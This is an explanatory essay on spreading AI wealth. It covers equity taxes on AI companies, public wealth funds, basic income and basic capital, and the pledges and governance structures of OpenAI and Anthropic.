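A large advantage of an equity tax over a yearly tax on profits is that the fund keeps its shares wherever the company goes. The other owners gain nothing by moving profits to a foreign subsidiary, since the fund owns half of the subsidiary too. The tax also reaches foreign investors. Bearer-Friend and Polcz give the example of a Saudi state fund with a stake in an American AI company. The United States couldn't easily tax the Saudi fund directly, but it could dilute the fund's stake.

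Companies would therefore want to leave before the tax applied. Sanders's bill would treat a company that moved its legal home abroad as American if its former shareholders still owned more than half of it. It would do the same if people in the United States still ran the company and at least a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income remained there. The bill makes an exception for companies that do substantial business in their new home country, so a company that moved much of its work there could escape the tax.

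These rules would probably stop companies from moving only on paper. They would do little to stop engineers from resigning and founding a new company in London or Singapore. A small tax gives people little reason to do that, but losing half of a future company might be enough.

### Is it a tax or a taking?

The US Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property, but not when it collects a tax. Owners would argue that an equity tax is a taking. If they won, the government would have to pay for the shares, and the fund would raise nothing.

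Bearer-Friend and Polcz say the main difficulty is that courts have treated a demand for money as a tax, but a demand for one specific asset as a taking. No court has decided which category a demand for publicly traded shares falls into. It helps the government's case that investors treat such shares almost like cash and that owners would keep the shares they already had. In 1929 the Supreme Court upheld a Maryland tax that oyster packers paid in shells.

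Shares in a private company are less like cash, and shares that carry half of the votes are even less like it. Sanders's bill also defines the tax as a percentage of the company's stock rather than a sum of money, which Bearer-Friend and Polcz consider the largest constitutional question about their own version. A fixed dollar tax that companies could pay in shares or cash might be constitutionally safer, but companies that wanted to keep the public off their boards would pay cash.

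### Separating AI from the rest of a company

Sanders's bill would make companies such as Google and SpaceX split off their AI businesses within 90 days, so that the fund received only AI shares. By comparison, the telephone company AT&T had nearly two years to break itself up after agreeing to do so in 1982.

After the split, the AI company could not run another business, lend to one, or share a director with one. The bill also bars any entity engaged in any other business from holding the AI company. Read literally, that would force Amazon and Google to sell their stakes in Anthropic, which were worth about $308 billion at the offering price. The drafters may have meant to bar only controlling stakes, but the text contains no such limit.

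The boundary between AI and other businesses is also unclear. A data centre counts as an AI data centre if developers use it to run AI models at scale, but the same building may also host ordinary websites. If Google's AI business were split off, Google's search engine might become a customer of the new company.

Taking shares in the whole company would avoid having to separate its AI business from the rest, but it would also tax unrelated businesses. A public fund could instead hold shares in an AI subsidiary that stays inside the parent company. This is less disruptive than splitting the AI business off, but someone has to check what the subsidiary and the parent pay each other. Separating out the AI business is hardly an issue for a company like Anthropic, which does little except AI.

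### Tying the public's income to one industry

Sanders's fund would hold shares only in AI companies. Most financial advisers would consider that reckless, but there is a reasonable argument for it. AI shares should do well if AI replaces many workers, and badly if AI falls short of expectations and people keep their jobs, so owning them is a kind of insurance against losing one's wages to AI.

The insurance would be small. If AI shares tripled, the payout would rise from $1,030 to about $3,090 a year. The fund would have to grow to 58 times its original value to replace the income from a lost $60,000 job.

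A fund that owned shares only in AI companies could also earn little when people needed it most. If those companies competed hard on price, AI might replace workers while the profits went to the businesses that used it, or to owners of land and energy. OpenAI's proposal handles this risk better because its fund would also own shares in companies that adopt AI. Sanders's fund would at least acquire half of each new AI company that grew large enough, so it wouldn't depend on today's leaders staying ahead.

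A public that lived partly on AI profits might also want to protect them. Kimball warns in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* (2026) that the government would have incentives to keep the companies from ever failing. The bill bans using the fund's money for bailouts, but Congress could still rescue a company with other money. The American Action Forum adds that public directors with the same goals would sit on the boards of competing companies. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating rivals, but a fund that owned half of each would still gain if they all charged more.

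Congress could also undo the fund by passing an ordinary law. It could sell the shares, leave the payouts out of the budget, or give the commission different goals. Alaska's experience suggests that legislators would at least be tempted to spend the money on something other than dividends. Shares in people's own names would be harder to take back, since every owner would notice the loss, but the owners could also sell them.

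## Cash, services or personal capital for everyone

Once a government has raised money or collected shares, it could send people cash, provide free services, or give each person income-earning assets. Senator Sanders's proposed fund, for example, could pay every American about $1,030 a year, or the government could break up the fund and give each of them about $20,600 of shares.

Trammell and Ho compare four proposals:

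- Universal basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, without conditions. The government might forbid people to borrow against future payments, so that nobody could spend them years in advance.
- Universal basic services are free public services that cover all basic needs. The Nordic countries come closest, but they don't provide everyone with food or housing.
- Universal basic capital is a holding of assets for each person, such as shares in an index fund or in AI companies. The law might restrict sales.
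- A public wealth fund keeps the assets in government hands and pays out the dividends. A fund that pays for public services instead, like Norway's, is closer to basic services.

Services can fit people's needs better than cash. Suppose one person in 100 needs a $200,000 operation. Providing it free costs $2,000 per person in the population. Giving everyone $2,000 costs the same but leaves each patient $198,000 short, unless they bought insurance beforehand. Cash works better for things like food and clothes, where people's tastes differ more than their needs.

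### Control over the capital

Trammell and Ho think the main disagreement is about how much control people should have over the capital itself. They order the proposals from least control to most:

| Proposal | What people could do |
| --- | --- |
| Gifts from owners | Nothing |
| Universal basic income | Vote for politicians who tax and regulate companies |
| Public wealth fund | Also have their government vote as a shareholder and collect dividends wherever a company moves |
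| Universal basic capital | Vote the shares themselves and receive the dividends directly |
| Universal basic capital with off switches | Also shut down particular machines |

The middle of the order is less clear, because millions of small shareholders would struggle to act together. Trammell and Ho accept that an active public fund might give citizens more influence over companies. Personal shares probably do more to protect people's income than to give them a say in how companies are run.

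In the extreme case, each citizen would own some valuable equipment, such as a rack of chips in a data centre, and could quickly direct it, shut it down or even destroy it. Trammell and Ho admit that this might sound "cartoonish" and would be very risky for critical infrastructure. They use it to illustrate physical control over capital, as opposed to a legal claim on it. Workers can stop production today by striking, and if robots did all the work, people with off switches could stop some of the robots instead.

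Unlike a shareholder whose dividends stop, the owner of a switch can act without relying on the courts. But a hacker might take control of the switch, or an angry owner might turn off a machine that a hospital needs. The switches would also give people little bargaining power if companies could quickly replace the machines or disconnect the devices.

### Why not just give people cash?

Anyone who receives cash can use it to buy capital. Trammell and Ho point out that people could spend a basic income on bonds, shares with or without votes, or even a family farm. Recipients could also own nothing and rely on the next payment. Someone who needs dental care more than shares can spend the money on that instead.

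Trammell and Ho give three reasons why a government might still prefer to hand out capital:

1. People might save too little or invest badly, perhaps because they are used to a world where they could always earn a living.
2. Concentrated ownership could harm everyone else. If a few people owned most of the world's self-replicating drones, they might use them to gain political power.
3. Some things are cheaper on a large scale. Small savers often can't invest in private companies, for example, but a large fund can.

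The first reason may not require giving people shares, because a government could invest part of each cash payment automatically and let people opt out.

The second reason is stronger, because people who sell their shares have little reason to consider the effect on others. Suppose a million people each own one share in a company, and a billionaire offers 5% more than the market price. One vote almost never decides anything, so each person gains by selling. But if most sell, the billionaire controls the company. Giving people shares therefore won't keep ownership spread out unless the law also limits sales or keeps redistributing the shares.

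The third reason mostly supports a public fund, which can invest and vote on everyone's behalf.

### An example: $20,000 at birth

Suppose shares earn 5% a year after inflation. A government could give a newborn girl $20,000 of shares, or keep the shares and pay her the $1,000 they earn each year. Spreading the $20,000 and its earnings over an 80-year life would pay her only about $1,020 a year. If she gets the shares and reinvests all the earnings until she is 18, they will be worth about $48,100 and can then pay her about $2,400 a year.

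| | Yearly cash | Shares she can't sell | Shares she can sell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Until she is 18 | $1,000 a year | Nothing | Nothing |
| From 18 | $1,000 a year | $2,400 a year | $2,400 a year, or $48,100 at once |
| If profits and share prices then triple | $1,000 a year | $7,200 a year | $7,200 a year, or nothing more if she has sold |
| If they halve instead | $1,000 a year | $1,200 a year | $1,200 a year, or no loss if she has sold |
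| If a later government ends the scheme but respects property | Nothing | $2,400 a year | $2,400 a year, or nothing more if she has sold |

The cash and the shares are worth the same at the start. If her parents invested every payment, she would have $28,100 at 18 and future payments worth another $20,000, which adds up to the same $48,100. But parents who are short of money would probably spend the payments on her childhood, which might do her more good.

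She gets $48,100 for the shares, so selling them doesn't make her poorer that day. But if she spends the money, she has no income from capital afterwards. The buyer probably already had money to spare. If 5% of the remaining holders sold their shares each year, 36% of the original holders would still have them after 20 years and 8% after 50.

Britain tried to create a "shareholder democracy" in the 1980s, partly by selling state-owned companies to the public. According to IPPR's *Owning the Future*, the policy made ownership more concentrated. Resale of the shares was probably only part of the reason. People had to pay for them, so the policy never reached those without savings.

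Banning share sales would keep ownership spread out, but at a cost to the owners. Someone who owes $10,000 on a credit card at 20% interest pays $2,000 a year in interest, while $10,000 of shares earns her $500. If she can't sell the shares to pay off the debt, she loses $1,500 a year. For the ban to work, the government would also have to stop her from borrowing against the shares or selling her future dividends.

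One compromise is to stop people from selling their shares for a limited time. Gardels, in *Address ‘Affordability’ By Spreading AI Wealth Around*, describes a plan from a discussion with Silicon Valley executives to give adults who vote in elections an investment account that they would have to keep for at least 20 years. The account would have time to grow, but people could still sell everything afterwards. Another option is to let people exchange one investment for another without spending the proceeds. This would let them spread their risk, though they couldn't use the money to pay off a credit card.

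A basic income that nobody can sell or borrow against resembles a share that nobody can sell. But shares can gain value as companies grow, may carry voting rights, and can pay dividends without new approval from the legislature.

### Older plans to spread ownership

The British economist James Meade argued for a "property-owning democracy" in *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964). He feared that automation could make a few owners extremely rich while most people competed for badly paid work, much of it as servants. He wanted most people to have a substantial income from property as well as from work. He proposed taxing inheritances and gifts in a way that encouraged rich people to leave their money to those who had little, and he wanted the state to own some property too.

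Inheritance taxes help with the resale problem because, unlike a one-time handout of shares, they can break up large fortunes in each generation.

John Rawls took up Meade's idea of a property-owning democracy. *Here’s How To Share AI’s Future Wealth*, by Huang and Manning, explains that he contrasted it with welfare-state capitalism, in which the government guarantees a minimum income but leaves most wealth in a few hands. In a property-owning democracy, people would have enough capital and education to "manage their own affairs". Rawls also accepted public ownership of firms, so Huang and Manning overstate his view when they say he preferred property-owning democracy to every other system he analysed. No country has adopted the full scheme.

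Huang, who works at Anthropic, and Manning argue that governments should spread capital before AI makes owners too powerful to tax. Their main precedent is the GI Bill of 1944, which helped American veterans pay for education, homes and businesses. They concede that a basic income could have a similar effect if it started early enough. The GI Bill is a less encouraging precedent if AI automates all work, because much of a degree's value depends on employers wanting to hire graduates.

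The American lawyer Louis Kelso wanted people without savings to acquire capital with borrowed money. He set out his theory in *The Capitalist Manifesto* (Kelso and Adler, 1958), written with the philosopher Mortimer Adler, who took no credit for the theory. According to Kurland and Brohawn, Kelso considered the right of access to capital ownership as fundamental as the right to the fruits of one's labour.

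Suppose a worker borrows $20,000 at 5% interest to buy shares that pay 10% a year. The $2,000 of yearly dividends repays the loan in just over 14 years, and she then owns the shares outright. If the shares pay only 4%, the $800 of dividends doesn't cover the first year's interest of $1,000. The worker, the lender or the government has to bear that risk.

Kelso's idea led to the employee stock ownership plan, which Congress gave tax advantages in the 1970s. A trust typically borrows money to buy shares in the company, the company repays the loan, and the workers gradually receive the shares. Thousands of American companies now have such a plan, but these plans give nothing to people who never get a job.

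In *Peoples' Capitalism* (1976), James Albus, a robotics engineer who worked for the US government, proposed a national mutual fund that would invest in automated industry and pay dividends to all adult citizens. In Trammell and Ho's terms, this is a public wealth fund, because people would receive the dividends without controlling the shares. No government adopted the proposal, and Albus later called the impact of his economic ideas "slight".

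The Harvard economist Richard Freeman returned to worker ownership in *Who owns the robots rules the world*, a 2015 IZA World of Labor essay. He imagines a robot that does your job as well as you do and earns what you earn. If you own the robot, you keep your income without having to work, but if somebody else owns it, they get the income and you have to look for another job, probably at lower pay.

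Most workers still depend mainly on wages. Freeman doubted that unions or governments would do enough for workers, so he wanted workers to own part of the capital that replaces them. He accepted that pension funds and ordinary share purchases could help, but he preferred employee ownership, partly because companies that give workers a stake tend to perform better. Successful companies may also be more willing to offer a stake.

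Owning shares in their employer protects workers only if the employer does well. An accountant with shares in her firm gains if it automates her job and keeps its customers. If the customers switch to a rival's AI service, she could lose her job and her savings together. A fund that holds shares in many companies, including the rival, would protect her better.

### What happens when people receive cash

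The most informative recent American trial comes from OpenResearch, a nonprofit that OpenAI's Sam Altman helped fund. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,000 low-income adults in Illinois and Texas who received $1,000 a month for three years with 2,000 who received $50 a month. Participants were between 21 and 40, and their average household income had been about $29,900.

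People in the $1,000 group were 3.9 percentage points less likely to be in the labour market, and they worked one to two hours less per week. Their partners' hours fell by about as much. The $1,000 households received $11,400 a year more from the trial than the others, but their other income fell by about 29 cents for each extra dollar, so they ended up only about $8,100 ahead.

Recipients' leisure time increased more than any other use of their time. Vivalt and colleagues found no improvement in job quality and no significant overall effect on education, though younger participants may have studied more. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports large improvements in stress and food security, but these didn't last. *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children* (Krause, Rhodes and colleagues, 2025) reports that parents spent more on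 their children and said they supervised them more closely.

People in the $1,000 group saved very little of the money, although they knew the payments would end. This supports Trammell and Ho's worry that people with a basic income wouldn't build up capital. But families on $29,900 a year have urgent things to buy, and people with higher incomes might save more.

Other trials gave mixed results. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) reviews 122 American pilots, which paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people between 2017 and 2025. Thirty of them assigned people at random and published results on employment. The average estimated effect of the cash was a rise in employment of 0.8 percentage points across these thirty, but a fall of 3.2 points in the four largest.

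The larger trials deserve more weight because half of the 30 gave the full payments to 151 people or fewer, and the results of those small trials ranged from a fall of 19 points to a rise of 20. Many trials also lost track of participants. The largest trial by number of recipients, in Los Angeles, paid 3,202 people $1,000 a month for a year, but 55% of its original sample dropped out. In the OpenResearch trial, 96% of participants answered the final survey.

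Jain Family Institute's *Guaranteed Income Pilots* (2024) argues that nobody should expect cash to pay for itself, and that its main benefit is to protect people from unstable earnings. This seems right for AI too. If machines replaced most workers, the payments would mainly keep people out of poverty, and it would matter much less if they discouraged work.

A trial that pays a few people for a few years can't show how a whole economy would respond. Alaska's dividend gives better evidence, because almost every resident has received it since 1982. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) compared Alaska with a weighted average of other states that had resembled it before the payments began. It found no effect on the share of people with jobs and a 1.8 percentage point increase in the share working part-time.

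Evidence from lottery winners suggested that the dividend should have reduced employment by about 1.7 percentage points. Jones and Marinescu think that residents' local spending of the money created jobs, which offset most or all of this reduction. Consistent with this, they found signs of reduced work in industries that sell to customers elsewhere, but almost none in industries that depend on local customers.

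That offset might disappear under full automation, because shops could meet the extra demand with machines. The dividend is also small, about $3,900 a year for an average family when the paper was written, so nobody has tested a permanent payment large enough to live on.

### American investment accounts for children

The United States began a small version of universal basic capital on 4 July 2026. Any child under 18 can have a "Trump account", and the government deposits $1,000 in the account of each US citizen born between 2025 and 2028. The money goes into the stock market, and families can add up to $5,000 a year. According to the US Treasury, more than 50 companies have promised to contribute for their employees' children. Semafor reported that the Treasury would also accept gifts of shares, and that Musk was discussing one.

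Fortune (2026) reported that by 22 July, parents had signed up 6.5 million children, 1.5 million of whom qualified for the $1,000. Some were still waiting for the money. About 3.6 million children are born in the United States each year, so parents had signed up only about a quarter of those born since the start of 2025. Automatic enrolment would reach far more of these children.

The accounts could increase inequality between children. If they earn 5% a year after inflation, the government's $1,000 grows to about $2,400 by age 18, enough to pay $120 a year. A child whose family adds $5,000 every year would have about $143,000. The government could reduce this gap by depositing more for poorer children or limiting how much families can add.

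Australia has shown that investment accounts can become very large if people have to keep paying into them. Its compulsory retirement savings have grown since 1991 to about 4.2 trillion Australian dollars, more than the country's yearly output, and Gardels recommends the scheme as a model. But the contributions come from wages, so a similar scheme would have to build up most of its capital before AI replaced many workers.

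### Anthropic's staged plan

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that the US government increase its support as unemployment rises. The rate was 4.3% at the time, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic (2026) describes three stages:

| Unemployment | Main proposals |
| --- | --- |
| About 5% | Investment accounts for more people, training grants, and temporary payments to people who lose a job and take a worse-paid one |
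| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance, payments for people whose insurance has run out, and rules to slow job losses |
| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support, possibly including a basic income, public wealth funds or much larger investment accounts |

Anthropic would make the existing accounts for children permanent and extend them to young adults and to workers in the jobs most exposed to AI, and eventually to all working-age adults. The existing accounts can hold only index funds, but Anthropic wants to let them hold AI shares as well. Its plan doesn't specify how many shares AI companies should contribute.

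Anthropic puts the accounts in the first stage because they need time to grow, and acknowledges that they wouldn't help people who lose their jobs soon. It would also let people withdraw money for retraining or moving house. A withdrawal could help someone find a new job, but if they didn't find one, they would have spent capital that could have paid them an income.

The unemployment rate is easy to understand, but it counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. Suppose 95 people have jobs and five are looking for one, so unemployment is 5%. If ten more lose their jobs and keep looking, the rate rises to 15%. If those ten stop looking instead, it rises to only 5.6%, and the country stays in the first stage even though just as many jobs have been lost. Anthropic recommends also watching other signs, including wages and how many people are in the labour force, but doesn't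 set thresholds for them.

The third stage is also vague. The plan doesn't specify which peak in American unemployment it means, the one of about 15% in 2020 or the one of about 25% in the 1930s. Anthropic says it is not yet ready to advocate specific policies for this stage, though it lists taxes on capital gains, consumption and AI use as possible sources of money.

Waiting avoids paying for a permanent programme that people turn out not to need. But if workers lose bargaining power as they lose their jobs, the plan delays the largest transfers until people are least able to insist on them. Starting the accounts early reduces this risk only if they become large enough to live on. At a 5% return, each person would need $400,000 of capital to receive $20,000 a year.

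## What AI companies promise in their charters and pledges

The taxes, public funds and accounts described so far would all require legislation. Some AI companies and their owners have instead promised part of their wealth in advance. Anthropic's founders alone have pledged stock worth about $112 billion. The value of these promises depends largely on whether anyone could enforce them.

### The windfall clause

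A windfall clause is a company's advance promise to give away part of its profits if they become extraordinarily large. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI companies sign such a clause as a binding contract. Its profit thresholds would be set as percentages of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, so they would rise with the world economy.

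The rates work like income tax brackets. The table applies the report's example schedule to a company whose profit is 2% of world output. World output is about $120 trillion, so the company earns $2.4 trillion a year.

| Profit as a share of world output | Rate | The company's profit in this bracket | Donation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $120 billion | None |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $1,080 billion | $10.8 billion |
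| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1,200 billion | $240 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | None | None |

The company would donate about $251 billion, or roughly $30 for each person on Earth, which is only 10.5% of its profit. A company earning $200 billion would donate just $800 million, so on this schedule the clause raises very little until a company is far larger than any today.

Higher donation rates would raise more money but could discourage investment. In the top bracket, a project that returned 20% before tax would return about 8% after a 21% corporate tax and the donation.

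O'Keefe and colleagues argue that directors could legally commit a company to giving away profits, even though they normally have to act in shareholders' interests. Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, allows corporate gifts to charity, and its courts rarely overrule directors who make an informed decision without a personal stake in it. Such a commitment could also help the company attract staff and improve its reputation.

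The argument is weaker for very large donations. In 1969 a Delaware court used the limit on tax-deductible gifts as a guide to how much a company could reasonably donate. That limit is now 10% of taxable income, slightly less than the donation in the example. Directors could reply that a court should consider what the promise was likely to cost when they signed it, which might be very little.

No AI company appears to have signed a windfall clause. OpenAI once had something similar, a cap on what its investors could earn.

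### How OpenAI dropped its cap on returns

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it set up a company that could take investment, but the first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Later investors had lower caps, and any returns above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the caps with ordinary shares and gave the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, about 26% of them. Suppose the caps would have let investors and staff receive $1 trillion in total. The table ignores later sales of shares:

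| Value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's part with caps | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The Foundation does better under the new arrangement than under the caps if OpenAI is merely very successful, but much worse if OpenAI captures a large part of the world's wealth, which is when sharing would matter most. The Foundation can receive extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, but these are unlikely to make up the difference in the last row.

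OpenAI's caps on investors' returns had already proved easy to loosen. In 2023 the company reportedly agreed to let them rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would raise a cap of 100 times the original investment to about 620 times after ten years.

Sam Altman said in May 2025 that the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not when there were many strong competitors. OpenAI also needed money from investors who wanted ordinary shares. SoftBank could have cut a planned investment by billions of dollars if the reorganisation hadn't gone ahead by the end of 2025.

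The Foundation still has formal control through its power to appoint the directors, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model. OpenAI had planned to end the nonprofit's control but dropped the plan after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities. The attorneys general then attached conditions to the reorganisation, including advance notice to Delaware of major changes in governance, but they did not preserve the caps.

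Formal control may not be enough in a dispute if the staff will follow the chief executive to another company. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. When the reorganisation took effect, most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, which makes such a conflict less likely but also weakens the Foundation as an independent check.

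The Foundation's 26% stake has since shrunk. The March 2026 funding round alone, at a valuation of about $850 billion, would have reduced it to roughly 22% if the Foundation bought no new shares. At November's valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 22% stake would be worth $275 billion. OpenAI filed for a public share sale in June, but ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reported that the filing was confidential, so the public can't yet check the terms as it can for Anthropic.

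The OpenAI Foundation had given away very little of this wealth by the end of 2025. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations that year, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). That is about 0.02% of what it owned at the end of the year, though the comparison is a little unfair because it started the year with only $14 million on hand and received its shares in October. It has since hired more staff and promised $25 billion, with no deadline, for health and for protection against AI's risks. In March 2026 it said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. Private foundations in the United States generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets a year, which would be more than $8 billion for the Foundation, but it is a public charity and has no such obligation.

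### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic's purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

This duty is hard to enforce. Under Delaware law only shareholders can sue over it, and in a listed company they must own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A worker who lost her job to Claude couldn't sue unless she owned about 24,000 Anthropic shares. Anthropic acknowledges in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the legal form doesn't make directors accountable to anyone except shareholders.

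It therefore created the trust, which elects four of the seven directors. The founders fill the other three seats through their special share. One of the trust's five trustee positions was vacant at the time of the offering. The four trustees are Neil Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Trustees choose their own successors by majority vote and can serve any number of one-year terms, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

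According to the prospectus, the trust has no authority over the company's strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). It influences decisions mostly by choosing directors, and it has sometimes been slow to do so. In early October it had filled only three of its four board seats, so the board was evenly split between its choices and the shareholders'. The chief executive could break a tie, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

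The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) described terms under which a large enough majority of shareholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority would grow over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written before the share sale, argued that outsiders couldn't judge the trust's power without knowing the details. The trust agreement was still unpublished in early October 2026.

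In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust. If so, the trust would lose a conflict like the one at OpenAI, where the chief executive and nearly all the staff opposed the board. The trust could still matter if the founders and staff disagreed, or if overruling it would embarrass the company.

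The trust will probably gain power as founders leave. The founders' special share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven remain in the company that holds it, while the trust's share never expires. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once the founders' share is gone, but thinks its members are better suited to ordinary corporate governance than to AI safety.

### What Anthropic's founders and staff have pledged

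Each of the seven founders has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic stock. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes this and several other promises. The table values them at the offering price of $83 a share:

| Promise | Approximate value | What could stop the money from reaching charities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Founders' pledge | $112 billion | The founders can change their minds |
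| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Anthropic owns the fund and has set no timetable |
| Employees' pledges | $20 billion | Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring |
| Anthropic's matching gifts to employees' pledges | $46 billion | The matching shares could sit in accounts with no deadline for spending |

Together these promises cover about a sixth of the company, counting shares it has yet to issue. That is much more than the 5% stake OpenAI reportedly discussed giving the US government, but much less than the half Senator Sanders wants.

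The pledge comes to about $16 billion for each founder, compared with the roughly $1 billion each would have owed under California's proposed wealth tax. Unlike the tax, the pledge is not enforceable. Anthropic's prospectus calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of what the founders intend, and the founders have not settled the recipients, amounts or dates.

The people who made the pledge may well keep it, since they made it publicly and breaking it would damage their reputations. But they could also put off giving for decades while still intending to do it. Many billionaires who signed the similar Giving Pledge in 2010 have become richer since then because their fortunes grew faster than they gave money away.

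The Public Benefit Fund is further along, because Anthropic has already put 846.8 million shares into it. Its board may add another 2% of the company each time Anthropic's value rises 50% above a set level, reportedly the offering price. But the fund is a wholly owned subsidiary of Anthropic, which has not yet published the details of how it will govern the fund.

All these amounts depend on the share price. The founders' pledge was worth nearly $80 billion at the last private valuation (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*), so the share sale added more than $30 billion to it within a month.

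The founders' pledges would redistribute a lot of wealth but almost none of the power that comes with it, because the founders will keep their votes even if they give everything they have pledged. Lichtenberg calculates that they could give away 98% of their shares without losing their say over the special share. A charity that receives stock may not get to vote it. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities.

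### Who could enforce or undo the promises

| Promise | Who could enforce it | Who could change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A signed windfall clause | The other party to the contract | The company and that party, by agreement |
| OpenAI Foundation's shares and control | The Foundation and state attorneys general | The Foundation's directors, under the attorneys general's supervision |
| Anthropic's trust | The trustees, the company and some large shareholders | Founders and employees together, apparently |
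| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Anthropic's board | Anthropic's board, unless the fund's rules prevent it |
| Founders' pledges | Nobody | Each founder |

A windfall clause would be the easiest of these to enforce, at least once a company had openly earned the profit, but companies could try to avoid it earlier. A company that suspects one of its research teams is about to make an enormously profitable discovery could sell the team to a firm that hasn't signed. There would be no windfall yet, so the charity due to receive the money might struggle to prove a loss. Greenman raised this kind of subtle breach in an online discussion of the proposal. A well-written clause would have to cover sales of technology as well as profits.

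The same problem can arise if somebody buys the company. The clause would still apply if the buyer acquired all the shares, because the company's contracts come with them, but a buyer who took only the staff and the models might not be bound by it. Inflection AI, a public benefit corporation, kept its public purpose in 2024 when Microsoft hired most of its staff and paid to license its models.

OpenAI's Foundation has some protection in a sale because it owns shares. A buyer of the whole company would have to pay for them, which would leave the Foundation with money but no control. Under the charter that loops examined, Anthropic's trust must receive notice before a majority of the shares changes hands or the company transfers a sufficiently capable model. The directors it elects could then try to stop the deal. The Public Benefit Fund has less protection, because anyone who bought Anthropic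 would also own the fund.

Competition could weaken the promises even if nobody buys the companies. Anthropic has about $900 billion of commitments to suppliers, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Of the total, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026. Suppliers can sue if Anthropic doesn't pay, so if money ran short, it would have to pay them before giving any more to charity.

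A company would also put itself at a disadvantage by limiting itself while its rivals did not. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as committing Anthropic to slow AI development only if the rest of the industry does too. Amodei has since gone slightly further, announcing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The company will evidently accept a small disadvantage alone, but OpenAI's experience with its caps suggests that promises that make it harder to raise money may not last.

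### The case for promising early

A promise to share profits has a low expected cost while large profits are still unlikely. If a company thinks it has a one in a thousand chance of earning the $2.4 trillion in the earlier example, its expected donation for that year is about $250 million. Once it has earned the money, the same promise costs $251 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted companies to sign before any of them had a serious prospect of a windfall.

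It is probably not too late for AI companies to sign the pledge. The 20% rate starts at a yearly profit of about $1.2 trillion. If investors paid 20 times yearly profit, a company earning that much would be worth $24 trillion, about 20 times what OpenAI or Anthropic is worth now. Investors therefore seem to think such profits are unlikely or a long way off, so signing shouldn't lower a company's share price much.

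Companies could also sign together, which would solve much of the competition problem. If ten equally promising companies all accepted the clause, none would be at a disadvantage to the others in raising money, and the public would receive a share whichever of them won. However, a company that refused to sign might then attract more investors.

Companies can make these promises without a legislature's approval, which is an advantage when Congress is divided and California has made it harder to tax shares. A company can also send money to people in other countries, which few voters would ask their government to do. *Democratising AI* (2023) describes the clause as a middle way between leaving the profits with companies and relying on taxes.

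A contract made now could also help with the commitment problem, but only while courts can still make the owners pay. Owners powerful enough to ignore tax law could presumably ignore a contract too.

### Are the companies buying goodwill?

Critics object that generous offers may help companies avoid stricter laws. A legislator who expects Anthropic's founders to give away $112 billion may see less need to tax them. If the founders later changed their minds, the public would receive neither the donations nor the tax revenue.

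The legal case for the windfall clause makes this objection hard to dismiss. Directors can justify giving away profits partly because the company benefits in return, and O'Keefe and colleagues count goodwill among those benefits. The promise can therefore work as public relations even if the company has no bad motives.

Gifts can also replace some tax. A founder who sold $100 of shares that had cost almost nothing would owe about $24 in federal tax. If the founder gives the shares to charity instead, the charity gets the full $100 and the government collects no tax on them. Whether that is better depends on the charity, but the founder rather than voters chooses the cause.

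In reply, Anthropic can point to the $40 million it has given this year to Public First Action, which campaigns for more AI safeguards. This suggests it isn't using its wealth to ask for weaker rules. That is a good answer about safety regulation but a less convincing one about taxes, since a company can want both strict safety rules and low taxes, and strict rules may burden its smaller competitors more.

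OpenAI responds that the Foundation gains as the company grows, so commercial success pays for charitable work. That is true, but this arrangement also gives the Foundation a financial reason to oppose any law that would lower OpenAI's share price.

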